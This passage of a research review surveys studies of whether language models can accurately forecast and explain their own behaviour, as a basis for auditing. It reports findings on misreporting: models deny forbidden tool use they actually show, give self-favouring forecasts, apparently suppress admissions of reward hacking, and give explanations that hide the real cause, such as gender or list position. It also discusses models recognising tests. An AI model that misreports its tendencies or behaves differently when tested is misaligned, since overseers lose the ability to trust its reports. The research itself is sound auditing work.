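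An additional experiment complicates the comparison with generic-subject questions. Models saw the capability items and forecast the results of a named model, which was sometimes themselves. Forecasts about themselves correlated at +0.41 with their own results, and forecasts about other models correlated at +0.21 with those models' results. But the forecasts about other models correlated more strongly, at +0.28, with the forecaster's own results. Models seem to have partly worked out the questions themselves and based their forecasts about other models on how that went, so the higher correlation for self-forecasts is not clear evidence of self-knowledge.

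An answer about "AI systems in general" can therefore contain information about the model giving it. If questions about AI systems in general predict behavior as well as questions about the model itself, asking about the model itself adds no benefit, but the model may still have drawn on its own processing to answer both. The self-advantage test is better evidence of whether it did, because answers that draw on the model's own processing should fit its own behavior best.

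Behavioral records gave a similar result. Given a model's rates in some conditions, Claude Sonnet 4 forecast that model's rates in the others better than the model itself did. Since Claude might simply be better at reading records, the researchers also had the six smaller models read their own and each other's records. Their forecasts correlated with behavior at +0.24 for their own records and +0.25 for other models'. A model with privileged access should have done better on its own record, because it could combine the record with what it already knew about itself.

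### A small signal left after the controls

A model's forecasts could be poor overall but still capture some of the ways it differs from other models. To test for this, the researchers calculated a partial correlation, which measures whether the model's forecasts still track its behavior after accounting for the cross-model mean. Suppose, hypothetically, that other models give in equally often on history and law, but one model gives in more often on law. Forecasting that difference would raise the model's partial correlation.

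For forecasts made from a description, the partial correlation was +0.04, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to +0.14. For forecasts made with the exact items in view, it was +0.12, with an interval from +0.05 to +0.20. Most of this correlation came from DiscrimEval (+0.15) and sycophancy (+0.21). The researchers had predicted a positive result for DiscrimEval but not for sycophancy.

This is the best sign of self-knowledge in the main results, but a model could produce it without self-knowledge. The cross-model mean averages only a few particular models, so a forecaster might, for example, notice that an item is confusing in a way that their average behavior doesn't reflect. The partial correlation was also positive in only 52 of 87 cases (60%).

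A more specific check measured how a model's forecast changed when the question asked about "you" instead of the generic subject. If the change reflects self-knowledge, a model should raise its forecast for behaviors it shows more than its peers do. However, the correlation between the change and the model's difference from its peers was near zero, ranging from −0.03 to +0.05 across four versions of the comparison.

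### Forecasts that favor the model

Models consistently gave more favorable forecasts when asked about "you" than when asked about a capable AI system. On the six evaluations where a high rate means misbehavior, their forecasts for themselves were on average 15 percentage points lower when both forecasts were based on a description, and 9 points lower when both were based on the exact items. On capability, where a high rate is good, they rated themselves 7 points higher than the generic system, so they were not simply giving lower numbers whenever a question was about them. The researchers added this analysis after seeing the test results.

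The wording of the question may explain part of the shift. When the smaller models forecast their own behavior, 72% of their answers were exactly zero, compared with 49% when they forecast the behavior of a generic system. A question about what "you would do" seems to prompt a statement of policy, such as "I would not", while a question about AI systems prompts an estimate of how often something happens. Even when a model gave a graded answer about itself, it sometimes reasoned about what "some instances of the AI" would do.

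A lower forecast is not necessarily a less accurate one. These are the signed errors for forecasts from a description, with negative values meaning that the forecast was too low:

| Evaluation | Error when asked about itself | Error when asked about AI systems in general |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | −8 points | +5 points |
| Reward hacking | −2 points | +31 points |
| τ² policy | −12 points | −5 points |
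| PropensityBench | −42 points | −35 points |
| MASK | −34 points | −19 points |
| Agentic misalignment | −33 points | −17 points |

For reward hacking, models were nearly right on average about themselves and far too pessimistic about AI systems in general. Over all nine evaluations, asking about AI systems in general instead of the model itself reduced the signed error from −19 to −7 points but slightly increased the average error, from 25 to 27 points. The forecasts were therefore less biased overall, but typically no closer to the measured rate. Blandfort and Pawar recommend asking about AI systems in general, with the exact items included, as the best-calibrated method. This reduces the signed error to −2 points, but the average error of 24 points is no better than the 23 points for questions about the model itself.

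PropensityBench is the most worrying case for an auditor. All twelve entries gave the same denial every time they were asked about themselves, yet the measured rate of forbidden tool use was on average 42 points higher than their answers implied. A model's statement that it would never misuse a tool therefore doesn't distinguish it from the others.

### Checking for concealed answers

Models might be able to predict how often they misbehave but not report it accurately, because developers train them not to endorse misconduct. Blandfort and Pawar tested this with a *list experiment*, a method survey researchers use for embarrassing questions. They asked the model how many behaviors on a list it would show, without asking which ones. In other runs, they left the sensitive behavior off the list. If the average count is 2.3 with that behavior and 2.0 without it, the implied rate for that behavior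 is 30%.

The test covered the six smaller models and four evaluations, with 100 runs per condition. The implied rates had an average correlation of 0.00 with behavior (interval −0.09 to +0.10). The models also continued their denials when promised anonymity or asked questions in the third person.

Some prompting techniques worked for only one model. Asking Llama 4 Maverick in slang, with a remark that models do this all the time, produced a correlation of about +0.47 on PropensityBench. The same prompt produced only denials or noise from the other models. Pushing models toward nonzero answers consistently made the correlations worse, which suggests that models that denied a behavior usually had no accurate forecast to give.

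In other cases, models did seem to suppress an answer. When the researchers described reward hacking more explicitly, as picking the wrong option for points, Gemini's average forecast fell from 75% to 0% and DeepSeek's from 44% to 8%. Some models also forecast the lowest rates of sycophancy in the subjects where they gave in most. Such a forecast is informative, but an auditor can use it only after comparing the model's answers with its behavior elsewhere.

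Blandfort and Pawar acknowledge that they can't fully separate ignorance from deliberate misreporting. A model that deliberately hides a tendency could also misreport its count in a list experiment. They also didn't examine the models' internal activity. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026), a later study of four open models, found that the internal changes that altered self-rated risk-taking were largely separate from those that altered actual risk-taking.

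### Larger and newer models

More capable models were not clearly better at forecasting their own behavior. The researchers compared the leading models with the smaller ones on the four evaluations based on single decisions or MMLU questions, because some leading models hardly ever misbehaved in the agentic ones. When the models forecast from a description, the correlation between forecasts and behavior was only 0.02 higher for the leading models. When they saw the exact items, the correlation averaged +0.36 for the leading models and +0.32 for the others. The leading models' forecasts were no worse when the question didn't ask about themselves, and they fit the smaller models' behavior about as well as the leading models' own.

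The 0.02 improvement is weak evidence that scale makes no difference, because its 95% interval runs from −0.12 to +0.17. An improvement of 0.17 would be about four times the average correlation in the main results. The researchers had planned to claim that any improvement was below 0.05, but the interval was too wide. Across all twelve entries, those with higher accuracy on MMLU tended to forecast themselves better, with a correlation of +0.48, though twelve points are too few to rule out chance.

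A quick experiment suggests that even the newest models lack some basic information about themselves. Variengien (2026), in *LLMs don't know who they are*, asked recent Claude and OpenAI models to identify themselves without a system prompt to tell them. They identified their family, such as Claude, but not their version or tier. Claude Fable 5.2 and the lower-tier Haiku 5.5 estimated similar scores for themselves on an index of general capability, and recent models underestimated their capabilities. Web access and the chance to test themselves by writing code barely changed their estimates. Most changes came from models inferring their training cutoff and assuming they were released after it.

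These questions concern identity and ability, not rates of behavior, but a model that can't identify its own version can't use text about that version. Variengien suspects that models base their picture of themselves more on text about earlier models than on their own behavior. This would fit Blandfort and Pawar's finding that the average forecast of other models often reproduces a model's own signed error almost exactly.

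### Training a model on its own record

If ordinary training doesn't teach models what their tendencies are, researchers might teach them directly. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B, Gemma-4-31B, Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek V4 Flash, each on records of its own answers to yes-or-no questions. In each training example, the model saw several questions of one kind and had to predict how many out of 100 such questions it would answer with yes. The correct answer was the model's measured rate, such as 83.

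They scored the models on their *acquiescence gap*. Each category of questions covers a certain attitude, which the model expresses by answering yes to some questions and no to others. The gap is how much more often the model expresses the attitude when the answer that expresses it is yes than when it is no. For example, a hypothetical model that expresses the attitude on 70% of the questions where yes expresses it, and on 50% of those where no does, has a gap of 20 points. The gap is a good example of an untargeted tendency, and it hardly correlates between models, so general knowledge about AI systems should be of little help in predicting it.

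Fine-tuning improved the forecasts for 40 categories that were not in the training data, but it also changed the models' answers to the questions:

| Model | Correlation before training | Correlation after, with its new behavior | Correlation after, with its old behavior | Average change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.46 | +0.93 | +0.74 | 27 points |
| Gemma-4-31B | +0.76 | +0.95 | +0.94 | 5 points |
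| Qwen2.5-72B | +0.76 | +0.85 | +0.95 | 12 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.17 | +0.72 | +0.71 | 4 points |

The training data describe the model's behavior before fine-tuning. If fine-tuning changes that behavior, a model that learned the data perfectly would mispredict its current behavior. Further training on the new behavior could change it again. Researchers therefore need to measure the behavior again after fine-tuning, or they may count a forecast as correct when it matches only the old behavior.

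This is clearest for Qwen, whose forecasts fit its old behavior better than its new behavior. Llama's behavior changed the most, but its forecasts still fit its new behavior much better than its old behavior, so the figures don't support Blandfort and Pawar's claim that Llama's forecasts also partly reflect its old behavior.

Before training, three of the four models already forecast their acquiescence gaps with correlations of +0.46 to +0.76, far better than the +0.04 or +0.24 in the main results. This deserves more attention than the paper gives it. The questions were simple and the models could see examples, so they may have silently answered the examples and counted the yeses. Interpreting these figures as self-knowledge would require a generic-subject comparison. Still, they suggest that models can sometimes forecast an untargeted tendency well when it concerns short answers and is not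 embarrassing to admit.

The training did not produce general self-knowledge. On DiscrimEval, the correlation for Gemma's forecasts rose by 0.41, but the correlation for the cross-model mean also rose, by 0.12, because training had made Gemma's behavior more like that of other models. Blandfort and Pawar subtract the second increase from the first, leaving a gain of 0.29 that may be specific to Gemma. Subtracting correlations is crude, but without this correction all of Gemma's improvement would have looked like self-knowledge. The corresponding gains were 0.14 for DeepSeek, 0.09 for Llama and 0.07 for Qwen. On sycophancy, the correlation for Gemma's forecasts fell from −0.11 to −0.34.

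In an alternative version of the training, the model learned how far its rate differed from a typical model's. This increased the remaining gain on DiscrimEval to 0.40 for Gemma but only to 0.11 for Llama, and DeepSeek showed a slight loss.

Training on single responses, as in the study by Binder and colleagues, did little to improve forecasts of rates either. It raised Qwen3-30B's accuracy on single responses from 34.2% to 70.2%, but the average correlation for its rate forecasts rose only from +0.13 to +0.20, and Llama's rose from +0.18 to +0.19. Blandfort and Pawar suspect that models can read out a single response more easily than a rate because no single run of the network represents the rate.

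### Limits of the comparison

The averages combine quite different tasks. To forecast its capability, a model has to identify the correct answers as well as predict its own, so a wrong forecast may reflect a lack of subject knowledge. In the agentic evaluations, it has to predict the course of a long interaction from its opening. A single percentage also cannot express a conditional forecast, such as that the model would give in only if the user cited a source.

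The confidence intervals may also be too narrow. They come from resampling combinations of model and evaluation as if the combinations were independent. But results for the same model or evaluation can share errors, and six of the twelve entries come from just three models.

The controls can't solve the problem of *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A leading model that never blackmails anyone in a staged email inbox may be well behaved, or it may have recognized the test. If it recognized the test, the measured rate doesn't represent what it would do in real use, and a forecast that matches that rate could still be wrong for deployment. However, using public evaluations should have helped the models forecast their own results, since their training data may have included descriptions of these tests.

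Adding close relatives to the comparison pool would make the self-advantage test stricter, and would probably improve the cross-model mean and shrink the model-specific share. The pool contains some related models, such as DeepSeek V4 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, but no near-identical models like the OLMo copies in Song and colleagues' study of grammar. Since the models showed almost no self-advantage even against unrelated models, a stricter test would be unlikely to reverse that result.

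The study also has no implanted behaviors for comparison. Fine-tuning a model to forecast its existing habits is different from giving it a new habit and asking about it. The +0.04 for rates therefore can't be compared directly with the 0.83 for attribute weights in the condo study, which used a different question, a different kind of behavior and a model trained on one narrow task. A matched test would train a model to give in to users at chosen rates in different subjects, then ask it for the same percentages with the same controls. Models might do just as badly, in which case the difficulty would lie in forecasting rates, not in where the behavior came from.

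## Explanations tested by changing the input

In a rate forecast, a model sums up its behavior over many situations, while an explanation concerns a single answer. If a model says it predicted heart disease because of a patient's age, it should be less likely to predict heart disease for a younger patient who is otherwise the same. Researchers can check this by giving the model a description of the younger patient, called a **counterfactual**. On this approach, an explanation is faithful if it helps an observer predict how the model will respond to counterfactuals.

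The weight a model gives to age or chest pain is usually an untargeted tendency. Anyone with some medical knowledge can guess a lot about it, which isn't true of the random weights in the condo study.

### Explanations that help an observer

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested the explanations of 18 models from the Qwen, Gemma, GPT, Claude and Gemini families. The test works as follows:

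1. A model reads a description of, say, a patient. It gives a yes-or-no answer and an explanation.
2. The researchers take a similar case from the same dataset, usually one that differs in at most two features, and get the model's answer to it separately.
3. A second model, the predictor, sees the original case, the first model's answer to it and the new case. It predicts the first model's answer to the new case.
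4. The predictor makes the same prediction with the explanation in view.

The researchers used 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets, which covered medical diagnoses, incomes, employees who might quit, and dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should hit. They averaged the results over five predictors. If A₀ is the predictors' accuracy without the explanation and A₁ their accuracy with it, the *normalized simulatability gain* is

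(A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀).

The gain is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations deliver. If accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.79, the explanations add 0.09 out of a possible 0.30, so the gain is 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30. A gain of 1 means perfect prediction, and a negative gain means that the explanations made predictions worse.

All 18 models had a positive gain. The first two rows below show the lowest and the highest:

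| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |

In the Qwen 3 family the gain rose steadily with size, but the commercial models showed no such trend.

Some of the gain comes from correcting the predictors' tendency to assume that changing a case would change the answer. When the answer stayed the same, they wrongly expected a change in 17% to 39% of cases without the explanation and 12% to 20% with it. The two strongest predictors made this mistake least and also gained least, with a normalized gain of about 23%, compared with 33% to 36% for the other three. An auditor who already understands the subject may therefore learn less from a model's explanations than the averages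 suggest.

### A model's own explanation or another model's

Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, whether or not it describes how the first model decided. Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer to the original case. These are the normalized gains for the top three models in each family:

| Family | With the model's own explanation | With another model's explanation | Difference |
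|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 points |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 points |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 points |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 points |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 points |

The advantage appears in every family and is too consistent to be chance, but it is small. Another model's explanation provides about nine tenths of the benefit, and the model's own adds roughly one more correct prediction per hundred.

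Mayne and colleagues interpret the difference as evidence of privileged access. However, the other model was explaining its own answer and had no record of the first model's behavior. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would quit. GPT-5.2 emphasized the employee's short time at the company, while Sonnet cited a combination of low salary, junior position, age and education. The two models then gave different answers about a better-educated employee who had worked there longer. All five predictors were right when they had read the model's own explanation and wrong when they had read the other model's.

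This shows that the explanation fits the model that wrote it. But a model that associates low pay with quitting will tend to both cite low pay and act on it, even if its explanation uses no information about its own decision. A stricter test, closer to Binder and colleagues' cross-prediction, would have the second model learn from the first one's answers before explaining them.

Many of these models write out their reasoning before they answer, which could also give a model an advantage because it could base its explanation on text the other model never sees. The Gemma 3 models don't write out their reasoning but still had an advantage, though it was the smallest of any family and fell to 0.8 points when the researchers included the smallest Gemma. The researchers also switched reasoning off in two other models and exchanged their explanations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an advantage of 3.4 points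 without reasoning and 6.4 points with the most reasoning. GPT-5.2 had an advantage of 8.9 points without reasoning and 5.7 points with it, but the first figure is imprecise, with an interval from 4.5 to 13.2.

So models don't need the reasoning text to have an advantage, although it may have helped Claude. Written reasoning could still play a part, because the researchers randomly varied whether the answer or the explanation came first, and an explanation written first can work as reasoning and shape the answer. The clearest evidence would come from models with reasoning off, in the cases where the explanation came after the answer.

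### Explanations that mislead

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors were wrong after reading it. In the ten models with reported figures, between 5.8% and 15.1% of explanations were highly misleading, with the highest rates in the smallest models. The predictors would have got some of these cases wrong without the explanation, so the explanations did not cause every error.

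In one driving dilemma, going straight would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 went straight and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did the same. In this case, the models' choices depended on the victims' gender rather than the principle they gave.

Explanations were least useful for these dilemmas, with an average gain of 6.0%, compared with 42.8% for diagnosing diabetes. For Gemma 3 12B the gain on the dilemmas was −30.4%, so reading its explanations made predictions considerably worse. Moral choices are among the tendencies an auditor would most want a model to explain correctly. When the models predicted incomes, their explanations were no more misleading in cases where race, sex or age had changed than in other cases, but they were more misleading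 when education or occupation had changed.

Random variation in the models' answers explains only part of what the predictors missed. For Qwen3-32B, a predictor that always chose the model's most likely answer would have had a gain of 77.8%, but the actual gain was 35.6%.

### The smallest edit that changes the answer

An earlier study, *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), had much more negative results. The researchers asked seven models to change an input so that they would give the opposite answer. In one task, a model judged whether a house cost more than $1.5 million from its floor area and how many bedrooms, bathrooms and floors it had. The researchers asked about all 1,600 combinations of these features, so they knew exactly where each model's answer changed. They did the same in tasks about income and heart disease.

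An edit is *valid* if the model gives the opposite answer to the edited input in a new conversation. Its *excess distance* is how much more it changes the input than the smallest valid edit does, on a scale where 1 is the distance between the two most different inputs in the dataset.

Suppose a model values a 2,000-square-foot house below $1.5 million, but would value it above that if its area were at least 4,000 square feet. Changing the area to 10,000 square feet is a valid edit but reveals little, because almost anyone would expect a house that large to be expensive. Changing it to 2,500 is a small edit but an invalid one, because the value stays below $1.5 million. A model can reliably choose 4,000 only if it can predict where its answer changes.

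When the researchers asked only for an edit that would change the answer, models usually made one that was valid but far too large. The edits by OpenAI's o3 were always valid, but their average excess distance was 0.16 for incomes, 0.42 for houses and 0.50 for heart disease. To make a house expensive, o3 chose the largest values for all four features in 46% of cases.

When asked for the smallest edit, models usually changed the input too little. On the income task, average validity fell from 97% to 36%. o3's validity fell to about 40%, although its valid edits were now very close to the best possible. Across all models and tasks, only 14.9% of answers were both valid and as small as possible, and no model exceeded 32% on any task.

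The researchers ruled out two simple explanations for this. The first was that models can't compare the sizes of edits. Reasoning models picked the closest of four inputs at least 98% of the time, but they were no better than other models at finding the smallest edit. The second was that the point where the answer changes might be unstable. When the researchers reworded the income question in 50 ways for Llama 3.3 70B, 91.4% of its invalid edits remained invalid under every wording.

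The reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 70B suggests another cause. In 30 samples from the house task, it computed distances correctly but never explicitly tried to predict its own answer. It often wrote as if the task concerned some other model that it could not examine. Mayne and colleagues then gave it a six-step plan that told it to propose an edit, predict its own response and adjust the edit accordingly. It followed the plan, but many of its predictions about itself were wrong. Validity rose only from 21.4% to 23.3%, and the average excess distance also rose, from 0.025 to 0.033.

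The result may understate how well the models can predict where their answers change. Excess distance covers only valid edits, so an edit that fell one step short of the boundary counts the same as one nowhere near it. A model could predict roughly where its answer changes and still fail most of the time because it kept its edits too small.

### Why both results can be right

In the 2026 study, an explanation only had to help someone else guess the model's answer more accurately. A statement such as "high blood pressure is the main concern" can do this without mentioning a threshold. The researchers also sorted numbers into broad categories, such as a patient age "between 40 and 50", so a predictor never had to know whether the model's answer changed at 43 or 46. In the 2025 study, the model itself had to be that precise.

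Even with explanations, predictors were wrong about the better models in nearly one case in five. A model can therefore have rough information about which features affect its answers, and sometimes report it usefully, without being able to report how large a change would alter an answer. This is consistent with the models' poor forecasts of rates, which also require a number.

The age of the models may explain some of the difference, because the 2025 study tested systems such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) found that larger models did better at a similar task. Ten Llama and Qwen models classified movie reviews as positive or negative and judged how the sentences in a pair relate to each other. Each model then tried to change its own label by editing the text as little as possible.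 The share of successful edits rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size, and the edits mostly stayed close to the original text.

However, Kalyvas and colleagues did not test whether a model had found the smallest edit that works, which would be impractical for free text. Finding an edit that works may also require little self-knowledge, since replacing "terrible" with "great" in a short review would change the label that almost any competent model gives it. Larger models are better at recognizing such words and rewriting sentences, and the study can't separate these skills from self-knowledge because it has no edits by a second model for comparison.

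When the researchers told models to identify the key evidence before editing, the edits became smaller and closer to what human readers had marked as important, but they changed the model's answer less often. The explanations therefore looked better to people but were less accurate about the model.

### Causes of unexpected behavior

Diagnoses and house prices are simple cases because the input lists the few features that could matter. *Would this change your answer?* studies behavior in ordinary use. Karvonen and colleagues took tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations between people and chatbots, and sampled up to 30 responses to each. Claude Opus 4.6 looked for something unexpected in the responses, then tried to find the cause by editing the prompt 5 to 15 times and measuring how often the behavior occurred after each edit. A judge model checked whether the experiments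 supported the conclusion.

One prompt asked Gemma-3-27B to explain an animation script that contained a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by "max", rounds down and adds "min". For randomNum(10, 2), the rounded number is between 0 and 9, so the result is between 2 and 11. Gemma worked through these steps correctly but then usually gave a wrong range, such as 2 to 9. The edits showed why:

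| Change to the prompt | Responses with the error |
|---|---|
| None | 26 of 30 (87%) |
| Rename "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" | 1 of 30 (3%) |
| Rename only "max" | 17% |
| Rename only "min" | 7% |
| Rename them to "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Add a comment that explains what each one does | 73% |
| Show the function without the rest of the script | 93% |

Gemma seems to have relied on what "max" and "min" usually mean when they appear together, even though its own arithmetic contradicted that meaning. Nobody deliberately trained Gemma to make this error or would have thought to include it in a questionnaire, so it is closer to what an auditor hopes to discover than most of the behaviors in other studies.

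A model's stated reasons can omit a cause of its choice. Researchers asked Qwen3-8B, with reasoning on, to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always picked *Phineas and Ferb*, which was first on the list, and wrote in its reasoning that the show was a big hit. When the researchers moved the show to the end, Qwen picked it in only 4 of 30 responses. This is a form of position bias, but a person who read only the reasoning would have attributed the choice to the show's popularity.

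### Training models to predict the effect of an edit

The investigations also produced training data. In each example, a model was given a prompt, its own response and a proposed edit, and had to predict whether the edit would change the rate of the behavior by at least 30 percentage points. The question included the original rate, so the model only had to predict the edit's effect. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 of these questions and Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000. Opus had investigated Qwen3-8B, but Qwen3.5-397B had investigated itself, so its improvement can't come from copying a stronger investigator.

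They then tested both models on hints, which the training had not targeted. One test used posts from people asking whether they had behaved badly, with the user's own opinion added. The other used multiple-choice questions with a planted cue, such as a professor's suggested answer. The model had to say whether removing the hint would change its response. Half of the cases had each answer, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The rates in the paper imply these accuracies:

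| Model and test | Before training | After training | Opus 4.8 reading the same conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, user's opinion | 50% | 87% | 78% |
| Qwen3-8B, multiple choice | 50% | 65% | 83% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, user's opinion | 50% | 56% | 65% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, multiple choice | 59% | 72% | 80% |

Before training, the models hardly distinguished the cases. Qwen3-8B predicted that nearly every hint had mattered, and Qwen3.5-397B predicted that almost none had. After training, the larger model ranked the cases better but still predicted too rarely that a hint had mattered, which limited its accuracy.

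The training also improved predictions about new investigations, including some from staged conversations designed to provoke misbehavior. The improvement was broader than in earlier work, where training on one kind of hint typically helped only with other hints or datasets of the same sort. Both trained models did about as well as Opus on these investigations, which the researchers had limited to behaviors with a fairly concrete cause. When they added back the behaviors with vaguer causes, the trained models did slightly better than Opus, perhaps because familiarity with a particular model's habits helps most when the conversation doesn't make the cause obvious.

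That familiarity doesn't have to come from introspection, since Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B predicted each other's reactions as well as their own after the same training. The lead author, Karvonen (2026), wrote in a follow-up post that the training results were weaker than hoped and that the lack of privileged access was odd. The paper suggests that the models may still have been learning the general patterns in the data, and might become better at predicting themselves than each other only with more examples. That is possible, but 24,000 examples per model is already far more than an auditor is likely to have for a new system.

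Predicting the effect of a proposed edit is also easier than finding the cause, because someone has already suggested a possible cause. The researchers trained the same two models to answer an open question about why they had behaved as they did. On the hint tests, the accuracy of Qwen3.5-397B's explanations rose from 59% to 68%, while Qwen3-8B's did not improve.

They tested explanations of the unexpected behaviors much as Mayne and colleagues had, by giving the explanations to other models that predicted the effects of edits to the input. Explanations from the untrained models helped none of the five predictors. Explanations from the trained models helped the weaker predictors but misled the stronger ones, because they confidently described specific causes and were often wrong.

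This is an important limit on the positive case. When a patient's record has eight features, almost any explanation will mention one that matters, but a long conversation has far more possible causes, including some that few people would suspect, such as the name of a variable. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the researchers selected behaviors that were surprising, and models may explain their more ordinary responses better. But auditors most need models to explain the surprising behaviors.

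### Tools that read internal activity

*Would this change your answer?* also tested three tools that interpret a model's internal activity as it processes text. An activation oracle is a model that answers questions about that activity, a natural-language autoencoder describes it in words, and a sparse autoencoder breaks it down into a list of labeled features. In earlier work, all three helped auditors find implanted behaviors.

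Opus 4.8 predicted whether an edit would change Gemma's behavior, first from the conversation alone and then with one of the tools. The score is the chance that the predictor rates a true claim above a false one, so guessing would score 0.5. Opus scored 0.814 without a tool and between 0.808 and 0.812 with one. The tools didn't improve GPT-5.5's score either, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 0.793 without a tool to 0.654 with the natural-language autoencoder.

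The likely reason is that narrow fine-tuning leaves obvious traces. If researchers have trained a model to keep a secret word, a tool can detect that word in the model's activity even when nothing in the conversation mentions it. With a behavior like Gemma's range error, the cause is already in the prompt, and the hard part is identifying it as the cause. The natural-language autoencoder often described both the edited part of the prompt and the behavior, but explicitly connected them in only 3 of 479 cases where the edit mattered.

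In a note added to *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, one of the researchers calls this a fair test of the tools but not the strongest case for them. The tools may be more useful for questions that researchers can't settle by editing a prompt, such as whether a model behaved well only because it suspected it was being tested.

This result shows that a method can work on implanted behaviors and fail on ordinary ones. It doesn't show that models are worse at reporting their untargeted tendencies than implanted ones, because the predictions came from an outside model reading the tools' output, and nobody asked Gemma anything. The causes a tool can detect are not necessarily the ones a model can report.

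## Studies that test implanted and existing tendencies together

To find out whether models describe their existing tendencies less well than implanted ones, researchers have to ask about both in the same way and score the answers on the same scale. Very few have done so. The main results come from the condo study of Plunkett and colleagues, its extension to open models, and a small experiment with introspection adapters, which train a model to state what its fine-tuning taught it. The results conflict on which kind of tendency models describe better.

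### Attribute weights in GPT-4o

Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each of 100 fictional agents. Each agent had five random weights between −100 and 100 and made a different kind of choice. In one prompt, the model plays Jason Bourne and picks between two central vacuum systems, one of which has more suction but a smaller tank and a shorter hose.

The researchers then had the models make 50 new choices for each agent and estimated the weights behind them with the regression

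log [P(A) / P(B)] = β₀ + β₁d₁ + … + β₅d₅,

where P(A) and P(B) are the probabilities of choosing each option, dᵢ is the difference between the options on attribute i, divided by that attribute's range, and βᵢ is the weight. The estimates correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the models had largely learned the preferences.

The researchers collected the self-reports by showing each model ten more pairs of options per agent, with each pair in a new conversation. The model had to report how heavily it weighted each attribute without stating a choice, so it could not infer the weights from its own answers. The averaged reports correlated with the weights behind the choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o (95% interval 0.47 to 0.62) and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini (0.42 to 0.59).

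In a second experiment, Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned the models to report the correct weights for half of the agents and tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The highest correlation they know of for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80.

The third experiment tested weights the models already had. The researchers created 100 new agents who made new types of decisions, such as Jean Valjean choosing between cereals. The models had not been trained on these agents' preferences, so their choices had to come from tendencies they already had. The researchers estimated the weights from 100 choices per agent and asked the models to report them, as before. They tested models that had learned the original agents' preferences, both before and after training them to report those agents' weights.

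| Weights | GPT-4o, before reporting training | GPT-4o, after | GPT-4o-mini, before | GPT-4o-mini, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implanted | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Existing | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

The models reported the implanted weights slightly better than existing ones, by 0.08 and 0.10 before the reporting training and by 0.03 and 0.05 after it. If the figures for existing weights are about as uncertain as those for implanted ones, the difference before the training could be due to chance in either model.

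Training on implanted weights improved reports of existing weights at least as much as reports of implanted ones, which suggests that the models learned something general about reporting. Part of what they learned may have been how to use the scale. A model might report a weight of 80 for noise, meaning that noise matters a lot, when its choices favor quiet and so imply a weight of −80. Examples with negative weights would correct this mistake and raise the correlation, even if the model learned nothing new about its choices.

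The existing weights are also an unusual kind of tendency because they concern what Jean Valjean would want, not what the model prefers. A model could both make the choice and answer the question about weights by thinking about the character. The two answers would then agree because they draw on the same beliefs about him.

### What common sense could explain

Plunkett and colleagues tested whether common sense could account for the reports of implanted weights by asking the original GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to report weights for the same agents. The original models' reports correlated with the fine-tuned models' weights at only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense was little help in predicting those weights.

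The third experiment has no such control, although a control is more important there. Most models would probably predict that a cereal buyer wants a low price and good taste, and would choose accordingly. A correct report could then come from general knowledge of what shoppers usually want.

A partial correlation that accounts for a common-sense guess can show how much this matters. If r_RA is the correlation between reports and actual weights, r_GA between guesses and actual weights, and r_GR between guesses and reports, the partial correlation is

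(r_RA − r_GA × r_GR) / √[(1 − r_GA²)(1 − r_GR²)].

Nobody has measured the correlations with a common-sense guess for the existing weights, so the values in the middle two columns are invented:

| Weights | Reports and actual weights | Guesses and actual weights | Guesses and reports | Partial correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Existing, with a better guess | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.02 |
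| Implanted | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.54 |

In the first row, the numerator is 0.46 − 0.24 = 0.22 and the denominator is √(0.84 × 0.64) ≈ 0.73, which gives 0.30. The same calculation barely changes the figure for implanted weights, so the difference between implanted and existing weights would grow from 0.08 to about 0.24 with the first guess and to more than 0.50 with the better guess.

These partial correlations could understate self-knowledge. A model may have real information about its preference for cheap cereal, but the calculation doesn't count anything that common sense would also predict.

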